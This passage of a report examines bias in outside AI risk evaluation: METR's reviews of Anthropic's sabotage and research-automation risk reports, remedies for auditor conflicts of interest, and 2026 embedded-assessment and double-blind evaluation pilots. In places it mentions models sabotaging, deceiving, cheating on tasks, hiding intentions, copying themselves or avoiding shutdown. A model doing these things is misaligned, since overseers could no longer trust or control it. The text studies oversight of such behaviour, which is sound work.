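The cause of this correlation is unclear, since learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be the ones who read them. The people most concerned about AI also developed much of this vocabulary, so a question about instrumental convergence partly measures whether someone belongs to their circle. A researcher who knows a lot about how models fail, but learned it in another part of the field, would look ignorant on such a test.

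A more direct approach is to give both sides the same information and see whether their views change. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, for several weeks of reading and discussion. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group's views had changed much.

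The two groups seem to have interpreted the same arguments differently because they had different background beliefs, for instance about how quickly the world can change. If the sceptics had simply lacked information, the gap should have narrowed. But the sample was only 22 people, and the concerned participants were all specialists while most of the sceptics were generalists with good forecasting records. Both groups had also been chosen because they disagreed, which probably made them harder to persuade than ordinary evaluators.

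### When METR reviewed Anthropic's verdicts

Since 2025, Anthropic has invited METR to review several of its risk reports. These reviews come closest to testing whether a developer and an outsider judge the same evidence differently. In the table, "sabotage" means harmful action by the model itself, and "automated R&D" means AI systems taking over research.

| METR's review | What Anthropic concluded | METR on the conclusion | METR on the supporting case |
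|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low, not fully negligible | Agreed that risk was low | The tests might miss some misaligned reasoning |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk very low, not negligible | Agreed | Disputed several supporting claims |
| May 2026, automated R&D by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Risk very low | Agreed | Evidence in the report inadequate |
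| November 2026, automated R&D by the models of July 2026 | Risk low | Agreed | An early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made Anthropic's argument in its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, and Anthropic also published a review by two of its own staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. This slightly lowered its confidence, but it considered the possibility unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, because Anthropic was revising the text, and supplemented Anthropic's material with its own measurements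 of the model.

The May review is the most informative of the four. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

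METR, the outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would likely have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field since its release.

#### A factor of two

The November disagreement was about a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when it sees or expects its models improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated this threshold since its previous report.

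In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

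Nobody can measure research speed nearly precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic and METR barely disagreed about the facts. They disagreed about how to describe an estimate almost exactly at the threshold. Anthropic's public wording was accurate and also the more reassuring choice. An outsider with access to the private version can catch this kind of slant, and this is the clearest example in the four reviews of METR correcting one.

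Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public documents, went further and read METR's October assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra called this the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's view doesn't contradict METR's review, because Cotra was judging the situation in October and the review covered the models of July. But the two show that people who share an employer, and therefore its donors and office, can describe similar evidence quite differently.

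#### Why the reviews don't settle it

METR accepted the main conclusion all four times, which is weak evidence that it was eager to please Anthropic. Suppose an impartial reviewer would endorse conclusions like these 90% of the time, because the risk is usually low, and a reviewer eager to please Anthropic would do so 99% of the time. The impartial reviewer would endorse four in a row about 66% of the time, and the eager one about 96%. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely, and knew only about the four endorsements, should end up about 59% confident that the reviewer was eager to please. METR's detailed objections would then lower that figure.

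METR's objections are also hard to interpret. Where their direction is clear, they suggest that Anthropic had been too reassuring or had shown too little evidence. One would expect this if developers lean toward leniency or if METR leans toward alarm. One would also expect it if neither were biased, because people generally hire a reviewer to find the weak points in an argument, and the weak points in an argument that risk is low are places where the risk may be higher than claimed.

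METR also knew Anthropic's conclusion before it reached its own, as an auditor knows a client's figures before approving them. Moore and colleagues think people are more willing to approve someone else's slanted conclusion than to produce one. The two sides did not judge quite the same evidence, because METR brought its own test results. Those results helped to change its verdict in May, so the reviews can't show whether any difference between the two sides' conclusions came from their attitudes or from what they knew.

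Anthropic chose the reviewer and agreed the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a review by METR staff of another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. But if a developer did veto a harsh review, the public might see only the mild ones, much as doctors saw mostly the antidepressant trials with favourable results. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when thezvi (2026) discussed the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

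The developer's own judgement also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic's own report also disclosed the filter lapse, and thezvi thought the company had revealed several alarming things it could have kept to itself. A developer with an obvious interest in reassuring people can still publish bad news, so comparing METR with Anthropic doesn't mean comparing a neutral party with a reliably optimistic one.

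Later events are so far little help in checking the four judgements. If all four had been badly wrong, and each situation had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of no catastrophe. The May review came nearest to a check against events, because METR could ask whether anyone had seen Opus 4.6 automate a field of research in the months since its release. Automated research would probably leave public traces quite soon, but a model that was hiding its intentions might leave none.

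## Which remedies have been tested

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how to make AI evaluators less biased. Researchers in other fields have tested several remedies for biased advice, audits and trials, and some worked much better than others. Disclosure is probably the most common remedy, but its results are among the least encouraging.

### Disclosing the conflict

Evaluators can disclose a conflict of interest so that their audience can discount the advice. Disclosure is popular partly because nobody has to give up any income. But it protects the audience only if they can guess how far the conflict has shifted the advice, and only if the evaluator doesn't respond to disclosure by shifting it further.

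Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both conditions. They asked 147 students to play a game with six jars of coins, worth about $18 on average. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

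In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the guess was high, and in one of these the advice sheet included a notice of this in large bold type. Advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned money if it was accurate, so the researchers could see how much the advisers exaggerated. The figures are in Cain's doctoral dissertation.

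| What earned advisers more | Average advice | Advice minus the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosing a conflict of interest more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect a warned listener to discount what they say, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Advisers with a conflict also gave higher private estimates, as moral seduction predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

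Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, so an estimator who read the warning had to subtract $4 more than one who didn't to reach the same estimate. Cain and colleagues found that people generally discounted too little. One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to drift toward any number they have just seen. In an unpublished experiment that the dissertation describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, but these warnings made no significant difference.

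Cain, Loewenstein and Moore revisited both of their explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), which included an experiment on house prices. A later replication of that experiment again found that disclosure made the advice more biased, but found little or no effect on the people who received the advice. So there is stronger evidence that disclosure changes advisers than that it leaves the people they advise worse off.

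*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three other experiments, in which disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, when listeners could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a medical norm of putting patients first. Cain and Banker argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect, because advisers often knew the true value within a narrow range and any advice outside it was plainly a lie. By contrast, a doctor who takes consulting fees from an opioid maker and overprescribes opioids may sincerely think that the patients need them, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

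Cain was defending his own earlier result, so he has some allegiance to it. But anyone can check how narrow the ranges were, and the researchers who studied punishment conceded that their penalties were more certain than real ones. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a similar coin-jar game a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

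Disclosure seems most useful before a conflict of interest exists. In three experiments with real money, Sah and Loewenstein (2014, *Nothing to Declare*) found that it could help when advisers were able to avoid the conflict, since some would rather turn the money down than declare it.

All these results come from simple games, often played by students, and professionals may do better. Large investors did adjust for stock analysts' conflicts. Still, disclosure has received far more attention than the alternatives, and Graham and colleagues (2025) call for more research on other ways to manage conflicts of interest in medicine.

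### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The best test of an alternative took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away its licence for false reports. But regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, while the necessary measurements at a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them.

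For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the audit rules for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, so it could not choose a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the auditor reported. In unannounced visits called back-checks, engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

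In the second year, the auditors' pay began to depend on their accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Duflo and colleagues also sent the engineers to some of the other factories, without telling the auditors, to see what auditors did under the old rules. Auditors reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors also placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A reading in that range keeps the factory out of trouble without being implausibly low.

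Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms signing up.

The factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report,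 since the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time for readings more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% for readings slightly above it.

#### Why the parts work together

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. There were too few factories to test each change separately, and some probably wouldn't work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. An auditor assigned at random but still paid $480 couldn't afford to do the work.

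There is limited evidence on the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy reward began. This suggests the reward had its own effect, although something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after a back-check there, apparently because they realised their work might be checked.

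This remedy was possible because a second team could measure the same chimney or drain within days and the regulator punished serious violations. Software testers could have another team rerun some of their tests, but nobody can check in the same way an estimate that the risk of catastrophe is low. Duflo and colleagues followed the system for only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

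The experiment is also better evidence about fraud than about the unnoticed bias that worries Moore and colleagues. An auditor who writes down a reading that nobody took knows it is false. Fixing the fee and checking the work may have less effect on an auditor who takes every reading carefully and honestly gives the factory the benefit of the doubt.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers can also limit bias by committing to a plan before they see the results. In medicine, they register a trial by publishing its design and main outcome before it begins. This stops them from measuring many outcomes and then presenting the most flattering one as the main one. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on any one outcome. If investigators measure ten unrelated outcomes, they have about a 22% chance of finding at least one such benefit.

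*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

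Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their main outcome. Without registration, their investigators might have called that measure the main outcome, and the later success rate could have looked much like the earlier one. This is the best evidence that registration caused at least some of the drop.

However, many other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin considered several explanations and thought most of them unlikely. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should if anything have made the results more favourable. A shortage of good new drugs also seemed unlikely to explain the change, because most of the treatments were already familiar. Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule out that ordinary care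 for heart patients had improved so much that new treatments added less. The NHLBI had also become more directly involved in running the trials.

Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials suggests that a change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the drop. In about half of the earlier trials, the main outcome was a surrogate such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with only 4 of the 25 later trials. Surrogates are easier to improve than survival, so this change could have reduced the share of trials that found a benefit. But the share also fell among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, from roughly 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

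Disappointing results are also common in large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) describes 120 very large trials, of which only 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Success rates can also fall when registration rules haven't changed. In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026), the share of fertility trials without a significant result rose from 3 of 5 in 2010–2015 to 9 of 12 in 2021–2025, as trials grew larger. Those numbers are tiny, but they show why comparing two periods can't isolate the effect of registration. Kaplan and Irvin themselves say that their study doesn't establish a cause.

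Registration probably explains some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but it shouldn't be credited with all of it. It also constrains only the choices that the plan covers. For example, a company can register a comparison with a weak rival drug and carry it out as planned. Risk evaluators also can't list in advance a danger that nobody has thought of, so a sensible plan would specify how to count expected failures and leave room to report unexpected ones.

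### Making opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what evidence would change each person's view. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week collaboration of this kind with people who were worried or sceptical about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and that each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

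The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose by 0.02 percentage points. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the worried group's small drop. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

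The project was better at identifying what the two groups disagreed about. They agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). They were also fairly close on whether AI would eventually do great harm. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human well-being, and the worried group gave 40%.

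Much of the disagreement was about speed. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

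Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. It would also help only if both sides trusted the evaluator.

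Events have since settled some narrower questions. In the tournament that preceded this project, superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by more. However, this doesn't settle their disagreement about extinction, because people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether it will kill everyone.

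Later work suggests such modest changes in belief are normal. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third reported that somebody had changed their beliefs. More often, the scholars came away with a better idea of when each side was right. One said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better. The survey probably makes the method look easier than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

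Opponents can do more when they can collect new data. Bowes and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about whether people on the political right update their beliefs less in response to evidence. They preregistered two studies and tested three rival hypotheses on 6,181 people. People who disagree about AI risk could do the same to test how a model behaves, but they can't use an experiment to check predictions about 2100.

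### What works on money and what works on belief

These remedies don't all deal with the same cause of bias.

| Remedy | If the evaluator wants the money | If the evaluator believes in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Helps if the evaluator can refuse the money, but can otherwise make advice worse | Untested in these experiments |
| Random assignment and a fixed fee | Remove the reward for a lenient report | Stop a company from picking a believer, but don't change the believer |
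| Back-checks | Expose false readings | Expose honest mistakes too, if the checker doesn't share the belief |
| A plan fixed in advance | Limits the choice of results to report | Limits it in the same way |
| Adversarial collaboration | Gives an opponent a say in the design | Does the same, but changes few minds |

Payment biases an evaluator because a lenient report earns more than a harsh one, now or in future. A fixed fee removes that difference if the company can't hire or fire anyone. An enthusiast's bias doesn't depend on the fee. An evaluator who admired the invoice agent would still have found the excuses for five of its nine bad runs convincing if a neutral fund had paid for the assessment. Some people have proposed such a fund for AI evaluators. It would solve the problem of clients paying for good reports, but it would need other safeguards against bias from enthusiasm.

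Rewards for accuracy can make even a sincere enthusiast check their work more carefully, but they don't help people notice a bias they don't know they have. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that a tie to one side swayed people's private judgements even when they gained by being accurate. Blinding, where possible, and a plan fixed in advance are more promising because they remove the opportunity to favour the product, whatever the evaluator's motive.

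Cutting off payment could make enthusiasm a bigger problem, because the people who still want to evaluate a technology for little money will often be those who care most about it, whether they admire or oppose it. In Gujarat, the central pool paid well, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed.

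## Rules for independent AI evaluation in 2026

The Gujarat experiment took away factories' power to choose and pay their own auditors. Developers of advanced AI still have most of that power. They decide which outside evaluators get access, sometimes pay them, control what the evaluators see, and can remove some of what they write. Evaluators themselves set most of the rules about who may serve as an evaluator. In 2026, several groups proposed giving these powers to others, and a few American states passed laws on outside evaluation.

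### Who chooses and who pays

An evaluator can test a model without its developer's permission if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, which could have declined or chosen another evaluator.

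METR and Apollo Research have nearly opposite rules about taking money from AI companies. METR refuses cash from AI companies and donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, but it accepts free tokens, which it uses for research, engineering and evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges the companies it works for a fair market price. The payment can't depend on what Apollo finds. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so contract fees are the only money it takes from them.

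Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. But clients' fees caused problems in two such industries, auditing and credit rating. Even when a fee doesn't depend on the result, the evaluator still hopes for another contract. If an evaluator earns $400,000 a year from one developer and thinks a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, the report would cost the evaluator an expected $120,000 in next year's fees.

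METR has no fee to lose, but it could still lose its access and tokens. Refusing fees therefore reduces the pressure on METR without removing it, and makes the organization rely on donors.

#### A pooled fund

Uma Kalkar and three colleagues propose a law under which AI developers would neither choose nor directly pay their evaluators. Their paper, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, is about independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Developers would pay in advance into a common fund, with fees that rise with the expected amount of work. One body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which IVOs are qualified for which kinds of evaluation. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay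 the IVOs.

IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject technically inadequate plans, then compare prices among the rest. The developer could object that the chosen IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay at milestones, such as delivery of the evidence, if certified staff had done the work and followed the plan.

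Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The ban on paying for failures matters because an evaluator paid per fault would have the incentives of a bug bounty hunter. They would also reserve part of the fund for repeating evaluations, which is the part of the proposal closest to Gujarat's back-checks. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat.

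Similar arrangements exist elsewhere. Publicly traded American companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, is a weaker precedent. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for it, but the board depends on Meta to add more. A fund that AI developers joined voluntarily would likewise depend on them to keep contributing.

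One practical objection is that the fund needs a law and, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet. Another is that there are few evaluators to choose from. If only four organisations could test a frontier model properly and three of them already worked inside the company that made it, taking away the company's choice of evaluator would change little.

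A more serious problem is that taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer gives it to someone else. Kalkar and colleagues would give it to a committee that uses competitive selection or rotation, not random assignment as in Gujarat. Even if its members judged honestly, whether they favored a plan to test for catastrophic risks might depend on whether most of them feared an AI catastrophe or thought such fears silly. The committee's recusal rules would more easily exclude a member who owned shares in a developer than one with a strong opinion. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in the proposal, since all four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and the law would create a great deal of evaluation work.

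A smaller change would let developers keep paying for evaluations but not choose their evaluators. The briefing *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has raised both this and pooled funding as options.

#### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, also objects that most current proposals would let developers select and pay the IVOs that certify them. It argues for making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the resulting harm out of its own capital, so it has a reason to hire good evaluators and to believe them when they report bad news. Moore and colleagues described the same idea for financial audits. A rating agency that gives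 a bad bond a top grade loses some reputation, whereas an insurer would lose money.

This works best for harms that are common enough for an insurer to price and small enough for it to pay for. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion of capital, and a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion. The expected harm is $20 million a year from the smaller accident and $500 million from the larger one. But the insurer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so the larger accident costs it only $5 million a year on average. The larger accident therefore accounts for 96% of the expected harm to society but only 20% of the insurer's expected loss, and the insurer would sensibly spend most of its effort on the smaller one.

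Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. If several competed for a developer's business, the one that most underestimated the danger could offer the lowest price and might collect premiums for years before anything proved it wrong. An insurer would normally have no reason to publish what its evaluators found. It isn't clear that insurers want this business. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

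### Who controls access and publication

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

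*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. This is a real concession, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review by METR staff. But Anthropic kept the right to redact, which can matter almost as much, as it did when the company removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report.

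#### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Their terms differ.

The fullest published description is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce. The lab's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining whether the company's tests would catch a model that deceives or manipulates people or cheats on its tasks. They can read models' raw reasoning and will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and must approve each person on the team. OpenAI also decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce will publish its requests and any that OpenAI refuses.

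OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about the internal-only models. The second restriction is probably worse for the public, given Apollo's point that internal use can cause harm.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them.

Apollo's team will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the team's terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from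 office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can tell the public.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

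Critics say the pilots fall well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

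OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The critics are right that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge, since Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but that doesn't make the pilots worthless. Mowshowitz also insists that they don't fulfil the pledge, yet he welcomes them, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

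OpenAI had already published seven principles setting out what it wants from assessors. They include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers accept such a delay because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when attackers can't use the finding, such as a finding that a company ignored its own monitors.

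#### Knowledge and closeness

The restrictions that Von Arx dislikes would probably reduce the attachment that Moore and colleagues feared in long-serving auditors, since evaluators who can't chat with employees are less likely to befriend them. But being able to chat with employees is also one of the main reasons for evaluators to work inside a company.

Evaluators could instead divide the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests sharing the most sensitive information with only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The same division could help with attachment if the people on site collected the evidence and colleagues who had never met the developer's staff decided what it showed. Those colleagues would still depend on what the first group chose to collect, and nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on AI evaluators.

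The hope of being invited back may influence an evaluator more than friendship does. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce therefore has to judge OpenAI's tests while still negotiating its access for the next assessment. Agreeing on the terms of the second assessment before the first began would remove much of that pressure.

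#### The double-blind test of Gemini

A developer can bias a test without influencing the evaluator if the test questions get into the model's training data, which can happen by accident. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 prompts, and a model responds harmfully to 10% of the prompts it has never seen. If 200 of the prompts leaked into its training data and it handles all of those safely, the test will show a failure rate of 8%.

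Evaluators who test a closed model usually have to send the developer their prompts in readable form. They could avoid this by running the model themselves, but they would need its weights, which developers guard closely. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without showing Google the prompts or receiving the weights.

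The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and Google and the evaluator each check that it matches the software they agreed to. Google then sends in the model's secret weights and the evaluator sends in its secret prompts, both encrypted. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave, the evaluator receives the results, and the enclave shuts down.

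Each side may also want to hide code from the other. Trask and colleagues let a party hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then accept code without reading it. AVERI used private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

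The guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together to break it. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* adds that Google's own services signed and checked the proof of what software was running, and that some of Google's code could not be inspected or restricted to the approved list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. The set-up therefore protects well against an accidental leak, but less well against deliberate cheating by Google.

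*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) uses "double-blind" to mean that the evaluator can't see the weights and Google can't see the prompts. The term may mislead readers who know it from medical trials, where it usually means that neither the patient nor the assessor knows who got the drug. AVERI knew that it was testing Gemini, so an evaluator who admired or distrusted Google could still have chosen easy or hard prompts, marked borderline answers generously or harshly, and set the pass mark low or high.

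The method did not affect what happened to the results. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI took no payment, graded its own run and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

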